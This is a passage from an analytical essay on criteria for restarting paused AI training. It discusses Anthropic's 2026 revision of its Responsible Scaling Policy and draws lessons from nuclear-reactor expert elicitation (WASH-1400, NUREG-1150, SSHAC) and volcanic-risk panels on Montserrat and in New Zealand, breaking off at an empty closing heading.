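The rule also has to be protected from being rewritten when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training temporarily if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The policy described in detail the safeguards required for the next capability level, so for that level it contained a criterion for restarting training as well as a trigger for pausing it. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

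The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), explain that the original policy allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

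On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to delay development in some situations. If it has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A delay could therefore end because a rival had caught up, with the risk unchanged. To check such a restart, an auditor would have to examine the rival's progress rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and the policy does not define how large a lead is significant.

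Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said that its fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

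The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an open statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work.

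Their argument about honesty is a good one, but it concerns whether the new policy is better than the old one. How the policy changed matters more for a restart criterion. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint board members. No regulator or auditor has to agree. A rule that an organisation can revise in this way is a useful statement of its current intentions, but it does not bind the organisation.

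The timing shows why such a revision is hard to judge from outside. The old policy had a threshold for models able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. It also dropped a promise attached to the old threshold, to make a positive case that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it raised the threshold after seeing its models approach it, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

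### Criteria that go out of date

The best objection to fixing criteria early is that AI changes faster than the criteria do. Anthropic made this case in October 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance to decide whether a model was near a threshold. It argued that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem with comparing models to the tools available in a fixed year. A fixed year stops companies from raising the baseline as ordinary tools improve, but the comparison may become a poor guide to the risk a new model adds.

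This is a serious problem for a restart rule based on a particular test, but less so for one based on a target question, because the number of serious incidents in the next 12 months will still matter after researchers have replaced every test they use today. The experts can also consider any new tests that appear before the evidence cut-off. The definition of an incident may still become outdated. One written in 2023, when Anthropic's models were essentially chat programs, might not have covered a model taking over another company's servers.

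Definitions and limits will therefore need revising, and pre-registration allows that. A revision can have a date and a published reason, and it can take effect before the next determination instead of during the current one. Anthropic's log meets the first two conditions. It lists eight versions of the policy in under three years, four of them between 24 February and 26 May 2026, with an explanation for each. In 2024 the company also listed its departures from the policy, such as finishing a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged these to pose minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months.

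The condition about timing is harder to enforce, because a company that is always testing a new model is never far from its next determination. A regulator could require that any change that makes a restart easier apply only to halts that begin after the change is published. If people discover during a halt that a criterion measures the wrong thing, they could report the result under both the old and new wording and let someone outside the company choose between them. Criteria that a company updates between halts also don't have to last for years. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and a definition that was sound at the start would very probably still have been sound at the end.

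## Nuclear risk: how regulators made expert judgment inspectable

For half a century, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relied on estimates of very rare accidents. Several early estimates fared badly when outsiders examined them, so the NRC wrote down more and more of the procedure for producing them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated the risk of an accident that had never happened. According to the NRC's official history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million.

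Their team used fault trees, which start with a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and trace it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers can then calculate the rate of a failure nobody has seen from the rates of smaller failures they have seen. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts to start it, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, both fail about 11 times as often. The rates of shared causes like this are much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a single pump.

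The NRC said little about such difficulties when it published the study. In its press release, it put the yearly chance of a person living near a plant being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion. After a congressman complained, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the general method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated" because of poor data, shared causes that the study team could not quantify, and questionable statistics. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

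The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged that the study had probably overstated the risk and that, if it had understated it, the error was less than a factor of four. No existing accident record could settle the disagreement.

Lewis's group also found that the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms during peer review, although the NRC had boasted of more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. The study was so hard to follow that many reviewers could not trace its reasoning.

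Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the agency accepted these findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, but they could still use them to compare designs. This is sensible because an error that affects two designs equally does not change which one appears safer.

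### Outside experts for NUREG-1150

The NRC's next big assessment, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered severe accidents at five US plants. Its analysts turned to experts where measurements and validated computer models were missing or in dispute. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, report that peer reviewers strongly criticised the first elicitation, which relied mainly on in-house experts and the project's own staff. This meant that some of the people building the risk model were also supplying its inputs.

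For the second attempt, the project recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. They received training in probability judgment, including warnings about common biases. An analyst then interviewed each expert separately and documented the answers. Together the experts gave about 1,000 probability distributions.

The analysts also helped the experts to decompose questions, which means splitting a hard question into easier ones. Suppose an expert has to judge whether the containment, the strong building around a reactor, will fail when melted fuel breaks through the reactor vessel. The expert might put the chance of a large pressure rise at 30%, the chance of failure after a large rise at 10%, and the chance of failure after a small one at 1%. The overall chance is then

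0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

A reviewer who disagrees can point to one of the three numbers, and engineers might later replace it with a measurement. But a decomposition can leave out a way for the building to fail, which would make the answer too low even though the arithmetic is correct.

Peer reviewers received the second elicitation much better. They could now see who had answered, what the experts had assumed and how the analysts had combined the answers, although this information did not show whether the 1,000 distributions were accurate.

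The method required that experts be weighted equally. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the drawback with two experts whose distributions differ only because they disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. Both write down their reasons, but the average is the same however good those reasons are, even though a reader of the documents might conclude that one expert has the better argument.

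### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

In the late 1980s, two large projects estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. For each strength of shaking, they calculated the yearly chance that the ground at a site would shake harder than that. Large earthquakes are so rare in the region that scientists do not fully understand what causes them, and well-informed experts interpret the limited evidence very differently.

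Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study for the NRC, covering 69 plant sites. Its analysts questioned many experts individually, some about where earthquakes start and others about how strongly the ground would shake, and then combined the answers. EPRI's study covered most of the same sites. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into teams that answered together, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of ground shaking.

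At most sites, the two studies produced significantly different mean hazards, while their medians were much closer. In an invented example of how this can happen, five experts estimate the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at a site as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100 in 100,000. The median is 3 in 100,000, but the equally weighted mean is 22 in 100,000, mostly because of the highest estimate. A similar panel without that expert might have almost the same median, but its mean would be several times smaller.

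Real panels included such experts. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) mentions one who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of a 12-point damage scale, would strike throughout the northeastern states. Putting experts into teams may have softened extreme views before they reached EPRI's calculation, but the studies differed in too many ways to isolate that effect.

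The disagreement mattered for policy, and several follow-up studies failed to explain it fully. In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI therefore set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The sponsors of both studies were now funding one set of rules. Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's review group, chaired the seven-member committee. It published its guidance in 1997, after four years of deliberation according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009).

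The committee decided not to rule on which study was correct. Its main conclusion was that hazard studies usually disagree because of how analysts organise the work, not because of the earth science. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. The committee did not examine the two studies forensically, and elsewhere in its report it attributes the gap between them to differences in both inputs and procedures.

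It identified specific faults in how past studies had treated experts. Nobody was clearly responsible for the final result. Experts had too little time to question one another, and some did not know whether to defend their own theory or assess everyone's. Some also complained that the analysts had put their answers into a "black box".

### Four levels of study

The committee's remedy was a procedure that sponsors can scale to the difficulty of the question. At the three simpler levels, a technical integrator, either one person or a small team, weighs the evidence and takes responsibility for the result. Level 4 adds a panel.

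| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | How they learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator | Published work and experience |
| 2 | The integrator | Also contacts researchers with relevant theories or data |
| 3 | The integrator | Also brings those researchers together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a facilitator who also acts as integrator | Workshops and individual interviews |

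A sponsor can use different levels within one study. Budnitz and colleagues imagine a bridge in Illinois whose earthquake risk depends heavily on disputed traces of ancient earthquakes nearby. The sponsor could pay for Level 3 workshops on that dispute and settle everything else at Level 1. The choice of level depends on how controversial the issue is and how much it affects the result, but also on the budget and what regulators and the public expect. A sponsor with a weak case could therefore choose a low level to avoid an argument, which is a reason for someone else to choose.

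### Proponents and evaluators

A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator considers all the serious theories and judges how credible each one is. A resource expert, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near the site, supplies specialised knowledge. One person may take different roles at different times, but everyone in the room has to know which role the person is in.

Suppose two seismologists each have a model of how shaking weakens with distance. As proponents, each explains why their own model is better. As evaluators, each decides how much weight both models deserve, and one might give 60% to their own and 40% to the other. At the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model to choose, but the weights they assigned across the whole set of models were very similar.

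That agreement makes evaluators' answers easier to combine than proponents' answers, but it does not show that they are more accurate. The answers of Dalkey's students also converged without becoming much more accurate. The workshops do have an advantage over Delphi's simpler feedback, because the experts hear the arguments and see the data behind each model.

A member of a Level 4 panel who insists on a single model has stopped acting as an evaluator. The committee recommends agreeing in advance on criteria for removing members who do this or who don't do the work. The facilitator decides on removals in consultation with the rest of the panel.

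Each panellist first gives their own evaluation, then estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would conclude. The study's goal is the second answer. The committee wants the final distribution to represent every technically supportable interpretation, weighted by how credible informed scientists consider it. The panellists do not have to agree on the science, only that the distribution represents it fairly.

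### Reviewers who take part from the start

The peer review of the Reactor Safety Study failed partly because critics saw a confusing document late. In the SSHAC procedure, reviewers can follow the work throughout and object to the choice of panel or how a workshop is run while the team can still make changes. The committee strongly recommends this participatory review for complex issues. Even a Level 1 study might devote 10–20% of its effort to peer review.

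The reviewers examine the procedure as well as the science, and the committee expects them to endorse both at the end. The committee concedes that taking part somewhat reduces their independence. A reviewer who approved the panel in the first month will find it awkward to criticize it in the last. A reviewer who joins late and had no part in the study would not have this problem, so a careful sponsor might pay for both kinds of reviewer.

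### Why SSHAC does not use test scores

Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights mainly for practical reasons. With unequal weights, someone has to say who the best expert is, which they call "difficult to defend in the regulatory arena", and then choose the numbers. They consider equal weights justified only if the experts are about equally credible and rely on the same information to about the same extent. The workshops are meant to create those conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments.

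This objection to Cooke's calibration scores is incomplete, because an organiser can defend a score more easily than a reputation. The more basic objection is that SSHAC wants what Cooke and Goossens call a census of scientific opinion, which should include even a seismologist who does badly on calibration questions.

In a census, the facilitator may reduce the weight of a view that hardly any other scientist shares, so the weights are not always equal. In the invented example, reducing the fifth expert's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 and dividing the remaining weight equally among the other four lowers the mean from 22 to 3.7 in 100,000.

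The facilitator may give an expert's view less weight only if the expert has had every opportunity to defend it and can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. In practice, the rule mostly lowers the estimated risk. Budnitz and colleagues see little point in reducing the weight of an unusually low estimate, because such an estimate hardly affects the mean. The expert most likely to be given less weight is therefore the most worried one. The sponsors, who included the power industry's research body, openly welcomed this part of the guidance. The procedure protects against a baseless alarm but weakens protection against a danger that few scientists have recognised yet.

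### The joint European and American studies

In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC jointly sponsored expert panels on the consequences of reactor accidents, such as how radioactive material would spread. These studies brought Cooke's methods into American nuclear regulation. The experts answered calibration questions, so analysts could calculate performance weights and compare them with equal weights. Cooke and Goossens count 98 experts and 20,461 individual judgments across the nuclear applications in their database, so calibration questions are practical in this field.

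Yet the sponsors did not let the scores determine the result. Cooke and Goossens explain that the panels were chosen to reach a political consensus, and that every expert received equal weight. Because two governing bodies were involved, equal weights avoided a result in which one side's experts counted for almost nothing. The studies are therefore evidence that regulators will collect performance scores, but not that they will use them to give an expert zero weight.

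### What the studies decided at real plants

The NRC's rule on reactor sites requires an applicant to address the uncertainty in the "safe shutdown earthquake", the ground motion that a plant must withstand and still shut down safely. The NRC presents the SSHAC guidance as a response to that requirement. The experts in a SSHAC study estimate how strongly the ground may shake. They do not judge whether the plant should have a licence. That decision depends on whether the plant's design can withstand the shaking and on the agency's other rules.

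A SSHAC study can thus affect a licence without deciding it, and it is hard to find examples where such a study decided a licence or a restart. A large seismic programme at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, helped to develop participatory peer review. Budnitz and colleagues describe the plant's hazard analysis as the work of a single integrating team that used geological data gathered for the site. The programme is an important source for the method, but a panel's probabilities did not settle a licence there.

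Ikata, in western Japan, looks more promising because Japanese reactors have gone through long shutdowns and contested restarts. Its third reactor is near the Median Tectonic Line, a major fault zone. *Development of Ground Motion Characterization Model at the Ikata Site* (Fujiwara, Ebisawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the project there as the first attempt at a SSHAC Level 3 study for a Japanese nuclear plant. Kumamoto, Okumura and colleagues (2022) point out that every major earthquake brings new knowledge, so analysts should consider a wide enough range of possibilities before the next one.

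The timing suggests that the study was not a condition for restarting the reactor. *PRA and Additional measures in 3rd safety improvement evaluation* (Yamasaki, Ihara and Kagawa, 2024) explains that Japanese operators must evaluate a plant's safety within six months after each outage ends, send the results to the regulator and publish them. The SSHAC work appears to belong to this continuing review. A list that the operator, Shikoku Electric Power (2022), prepared for the review seems to give 2024 as the date for the SSHAC item. If so, the study could still change what the operator does next at the running reactor.

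Regulators have accepted elicitation as a way to produce one uncertain input to a decision they make under other rules. Neither plant is a clear precedent for giving it the larger role of deciding, from pooled probabilities, whether to resume.

### Acceptance, cost and repeatability

Expert elicitation is widely accepted in that role. The NRC has written a staff position on using it for nuclear waste, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) extends that guidance to the agency's decisions more generally. There is much less evidence from courts. SSHAC designed its method to stand up in an administrative hearing, but its members said they did not know whether any particular study would be useful for regulating nuclear plants.

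The method is expensive. Budnitz and colleagues had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more on an important study and its supporting science. A Level 4 panel also takes time because it needs several workshops, with interviews between them. A Level 1 study is much quicker and cheaper, but it lacks the debate and independent panel that make the higher levels persuasive.

When nobody can check a procedure's answers, the fairest test is whether repeating it gives similar results. The Livermore and EPRI studies provided such a test by accident, and their mean estimates disagreed. SSHAC aimed for independent groups following its guidance to reach "comparable" results, meaning results whose uncertainty ranges overlap. It also hoped that a study would remain valid for five to ten years unless major new evidence appeared. Overlap is a lenient standard, because two very wide ranges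 will nearly always overlap. If a decision depends on whether the mean is above a limit, two comparable studies could still lead to opposite decisions. Officials could at least use the written record to find the step where the studies diverged, which they could not fully do in 1989.

Operating experience helps very little. The table shows, for three accident rates, how likely a fleet of 100 similar reactors is to run for 30 years without a severe accident, assuming that accidents happen independently.

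| Severe accidents per reactor per year | Chance of none in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |

The highest rate is more than 30 times the lowest, yet three decades without an accident would not be surprising under any of the rates. One accident would favour the higher rates without proving the lowest wrong. Estimates for a single plant are even harder to check, because no plant runs for 10,000 years.

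Engineers can count how often pumps fail to start, and seismologists can compare their models with recordings of smaller earthquakes. These checks can expose a bad estimate and would also make good calibration questions, but they reveal much less about shared causes of failure or a sequence of failures that nobody put in the fault tree.

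## Volcanic risk: repeated forecasts and decisions to let people return

Forecasts about a restless volcano can be checked within months, while no reactor runs for the 10,000 years it could take to check a forecast about its safety. Volcanologists also face a decision much like a restart when people who have left a danger area want to go back. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, a panel using Cooke's classical model advised officials for more than 17 years. In New Zealand, GNS Science, the institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, has used elicited probabilities since 2013 to decide whether its own staff may go near a crater.

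### A standing panel on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995. Its lava domes collapsed and released pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and rock. The eruption destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that about 60% of the island was evacuated and puts the economic losses by 2001 at over a billion US dollars. Keeping people out was expensive, but in June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people who were inside the exclusion zone.

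The UK government, which is responsible for managing the risk, appointed a panel of scientists. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, the first full risk assessment began at a meeting in Antigua on 2–5 December 1997, and both the scientific team and risk professionals contributed. A Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003 and usually met every six months. The observatory gave day-to-day warnings, while the committee brought in outside experts to consider the year ahead.

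Aspinall and Wadge (2015) explain in *Risk assessment case history* why they and the other assessors kept the same method from 1997 onwards. A new model or assumption could have greatly changed the estimated risk when the volcano had not changed, and officials would then have had reason to doubt both the old and new estimates.

The eruption also stopped and restarted several times. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues list five phases of lava extrusion between November 1995 and February 2010, with gaps of about nine to 25 months. During each gap, anyone hoping to return needed to know whether the eruption had ended or only paused.

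### From scenarios to a person's yearly risk

At a typical meeting, the experts reviewed the monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. They then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios over the next 12 months, such as a large dome collapse or an explosion. The experts found the process burdensome, which limited the number of scenarios. The analysts used Cooke's model to pool the answers.

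*Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013) gives a typical question: given current conditions, what is the probability that the first significant development in the next year will be the resumption of lava extrusion? The committee's median answer was 34.1%, with a credible interval from 6.3% to 66.1%. Asking for a range around a probability lets an analyst pool judgments about a yes-or-no event in the same way as quantiles, but the event's outcome can't show whether the range was too wide.

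Some of that uncertainty is about how much we can learn about the future from the past. *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (2017) found that experts largely agreed on how to interpret a volcano's current behaviour but were far less clear about how that behaviour fitted longer patterns at volcanoes of that type.

To turn scenarios into risks, the analysts simulated many possible years on a computer. Suppose the panel gives a large collapse a 10% chance, 5% of such collapses would reach a certain village, and each would kill a given resident with a probability of 20%. That resident's yearly risk of death is

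0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The simulation repeats such calculations with different plausible values, so it also gives the uncertainty in the result.

The committee reported this individual risk on a scale next to familiar hazards and occupations, a format the island's authorities liked. It also calculated the added risk for people working in particular areas, and the chance that the volcano would kill at least a given number of people. That last measure matters because moving twice as many people into a village can double the expected deaths without changing any resident's risk.

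The committee published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks of each meeting. An assessment was valid only until the next significant event, after which the experts had to update it.

### How officials used the estimates

In May 2003, the committee compared the risk of mass casualties under the existing evacuation boundary with the risk under a larger one. Officials could see how much safety they would gain by moving more people, but they had no agreed standard for deciding whether the gain was worth it. Aspinall and Wadge point out that nobody had established a tolerable level of volcanic risk for the public, on Montserrat or anywhere else.

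The observatory recommended changes to the official hazard level, which determined what people could do in each zone. The authorities didn't formally explain their decisions to the committee, so Aspinall and Wadge can link few if any changes in the zone boundaries to specific advice, although most were consistent with the estimated risk. Montserrat is therefore a precedent for using elicitation to inform decisions about access, but not for a rule under which an estimated probability determines whether people may return.

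The restrictions probably saved lives. Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt or killed people if officials had not updated the access rules. By the time Aspinall and Wadge wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Officials might have imposed many of the same restrictions with only the observatory's advice, so we cannot tell how much the elicitation contributed.

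### Checking 110 forecasts

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 scenario probabilities with what happened, using a measure that weather forecasters also use. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The Brier Skill Score compares this with the score of an uninformed baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

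A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill. Suppose the panel gives a collapse a 10% chance and the baseline forecast is 30%. If there is no collapse, the panel's skill is 1 − 0.01/0.09 = 0.89. If there is a collapse, its skill is 1 − 0.81/0.49 = −0.65.

The table gives the results from Aspinall's lecture, with the last row calculated from the other two.

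| Forecasts | Number | Better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 (81%) |
| Other | 35 | 23 (66%) |

The lecture and the 2015 summary both give 83% for the life-critical forecasts. That fits 62 successes rather than 61, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. More importantly, Aspinall notes that the failures included some important life-threatening scenarios.

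A high share of positive scores is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose a dangerous event happens in 20% of years. The baseline always gives it 20%, and a complacent forecaster always gives it 5%. The forecaster beats the baseline in the 80% of years when nothing happens, but does much worse in the years when the event happens. The forecaster's average Brier score is therefore 0.183, which is worse than the baseline's 0.160. Nothing suggests that the Montserrat panel behaved like this, but the share of positive scores cannot rule it out. The average score over all the forecasts would be a better test.

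The 110 forecasts also provide less evidence than 110 separate experiments would. Forecasts usually covered a year and the committee usually met every six months, so one quiet period could make two sets of forecasts look good. The test doesn't show whether Cooke's weights did better than equal weights would have.

More reassuringly, Aspinall and Wadge report that over 17 years no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity, so the panel apparently never overlooked a serious danger.

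### GNS Science's limits for its own staff

A near miss led to New Zealand's procedure. According to GNS Science's *New Zealand* (2015), three of its field staff left the Te Maari crater on Mount Tongariro in November 2012 minutes before it erupted unexpectedly. GNS wanted a consistent way to decide when such visits were too dangerous.

When a volcano is restless, a moderator emails the monitoring team to ask each member for a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability of an eruption within a stated period that would reach beyond a stated area. The period is normally 13 weeks during minor unrest, four weeks during heightened unrest and one week during an eruption. Any member can call for a new estimate sooner.

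At least eight people must answer, including at least one each from geology, geochemistry and geophysics. Only the moderator knows who took part. The moderator pools all the estimates, counting each best estimate twice, and uses the 84th percentile, a value higher than 84% of them. This makes the result cautious, although members disagree about what "lowest" and "highest" mean.

A spreadsheet then converts the estimate into an hourly risk of death at different distances from the vent. It allows for eruptions of different sizes and for the chance that flying rocks or a pyroclastic flow would reach and kill a person at each distance. As of 2018, GNS applied these limits:

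| Risk of death per hour | Who has to approve the visit |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Nobody beyond standard procedures |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Head of volcanology |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Head of volcanology and the natural hazards director |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | No access |

The lowest limit comes from workplace safety. Many organisations treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most a worker should face. GNS estimated that active field staff spend about ten hours a year in the most dangerous places, so an hourly risk of 1 in 100,000 would reach that yearly limit.

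Riskier visits need approval from people further removed from the fieldwork, because volcanologists have long accepted serious danger to collect valuable data. Staff must also consent, and nobody may pressure them to go. Managers set the limits and discussed the ban on access with the board of directors, so the people estimating the probability don't decide alone how much risk is acceptable. But the managers also helped design the tool, and everyone involved works for or governs GNS. GNS said it would reconsider the ban in a national or global crisis to which its staff could make a unique and vital contribution.

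GNS later applied the procedure to the conditions before the 2012 near miss. The rules would have required the head of volcanology to approve the visit but would not have prohibited it. In 2012 the scientists had underestimated the danger of pyroclastic flows at Te Maari. Including these flows in the exercise nearly doubled the distance from the vent at which the risk exceeded the lowest limit, and nearly tripled the area.

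Staying away from the volcano has also forced GNS to forgo some measurements, and some of its scientists would argue that this made the volcano harder to interpret. Halting a training run can create the same difficulty, because the company learns less about how the model behaves in training while the run is stopped.

### Public access at Tongariro

New Zealand's Department of Conservation, which manages public access to the national parks, faced a similar decision about reopening the walking track at Tongariro after the eruptions of August and November 2012. The department measures visitor risk per trip and sets different limits for different groups. It assumes that someone on a short walk to a waterfall will accept less risk than a mountaineer in midwinter.

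In October 2012, a group of experts estimated the chance of another eruption like August's, and of a larger one, in the following three months. They also estimated how many rocks would land at a given distance and how big the rocks would be. The volcano erupted again in November, less violently than in August. Whether that counts as an eruption "like August's" depends on how similar it has to be. Even a smaller eruption can kill someone near the crater.

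A limit on the risk per trip can also hide the total risk to people who go often. If each trip carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, a guide who makes 200 trips a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, which is 20 times the usual workplace maximum.

### Whakaari before and after the 2019 eruption

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano about 50 km off New Zealand's North Island. When it erupted on the afternoon of 9 December 2019, 47 people were there (Reuters, *Likelihood of second volcanic eruption on White Island increases*, 2019), and 22 of them died.

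GeoNet (2019), GNS's monitoring service, lists expert estimates from 29 October, 18 November and 2 December, all made for staff safety. On 2 December, a week before the eruption, the experts put the chance of an eruption within four weeks at 8–14%. The table converts this to a daily probability and adds figures from GNS Science's *Latest calculations show “medium likelihood” of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (2019) and Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019).

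| Date in 2019 | Estimated chance of an eruption within 24 hours | Public alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 0.1–0.2% | 1 |
| 2 December | 0.3–0.5% | 2 |
| 11 December | 40–60% | 3 |
| 12 December | 50–60% | 2 |

GeoNet gives a four-week window for October and a 13-week window for December, but the two are almost certainly swapped. GNS usually used a four-week window at alert level 2. Only a four-week window for December fits GeoNet's statement that the risk on 15 December, when the daily estimate was 30–45%, was about 100 times higher than in early December.

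The eruption does not show that the estimate of 2 December was wrong, because scientists who give an 11% chance in each of nine separate four-week periods should expect about one eruption. Their estimate was also higher than the 5% that the volcano's record since 2011 would suggest. At a later trial, Gill Jolly of GNS explained that volcanologists forecast probabilities and avoid the word "prediction", which implies knowing what will happen and when (Newstalk ZB, *Whakaari/White Island trial*).

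The estimates after the eruption did worse. No second explosion followed, and over the next several days a constant forecast based on the volcano's past record would have scored better. The scientists may have been unlucky, but they were also used to judging unrest over weeks or months, and now had to estimate the chance of another explosion within a day, with magma probably close to the surface. They may also have given higher figures because recovery teams' lives were at stake.

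The decision on access to the vent depended little on the exact estimate of the chance of an eruption. GNS assumes that any eruption would kill a person standing there, so its limit of a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per hour corresponds to a 2.4% chance of an eruption per day. The vent would still have been out of bounds if the real chance had been a tenth of the estimate. A decision rule can work with inaccurate estimates when they are far from the limit.

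### Who the limits protected

Spread evenly over four weeks, the 2 December estimate of 8–14% meant a risk of between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,500 for each hour a visitor spent at the vent. An hour there carried more risk than the usual workplace maximum for a whole year, and under the same rules a GNS employee would have needed approval from both managers. The risk was lower further away. According to Newshub's *'No-go zone': Latest GNS map shows risk levels at Whakaari/White Island* (2019), GNS's map from that day allowed staff near the crater "with appropriate workplan and permissions".

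These limits did not apply to tourists. GNS used the results internally, and in earlier years its staff had sometimes been barred from places that the public could still visit. GNS publicly announced on those occasions that its staff were staying away, but it had no rule for closing an area to tours. Tourists arguably need a stricter limit, because they usually know less about volcanoes than GNS's staff and aren't collecting data that might save other people. A tour company could reply that a tourist goes only once, but that argument would not cover its guides, who go repeatedly.

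The public alert level described the volcano's current activity, and GNS warned people not to treat it as a forecast. The level was 2 on both 2 and 12 December, although the estimated daily chance of an eruption had risen more than a hundredfold. The volcanologist Shane Cronin later wrote that the visitors and guides had not known how likely an eruption was or what it could do to them. With hindsight, he put the chance at 10% over 48 hours, while the estimate of 2 December implied about 1%.

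In November 2020, WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties, including GNS. According to 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023), GNS pleaded guilty to a reduced charge and accepted that it should have exchanged information in a more structured way with the helicopter operators that carried its staff. The reduced charge did not concern the tours or allege that this failure exposed the pilots to a risk of death or serious injury. SunLive's *Whakaari eruption coronial inquest to begin* reports that the coroner planned a second phase for 2026 on the oversight of tours and how people managed the risks before the eruption.

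### What a restart panel could copy

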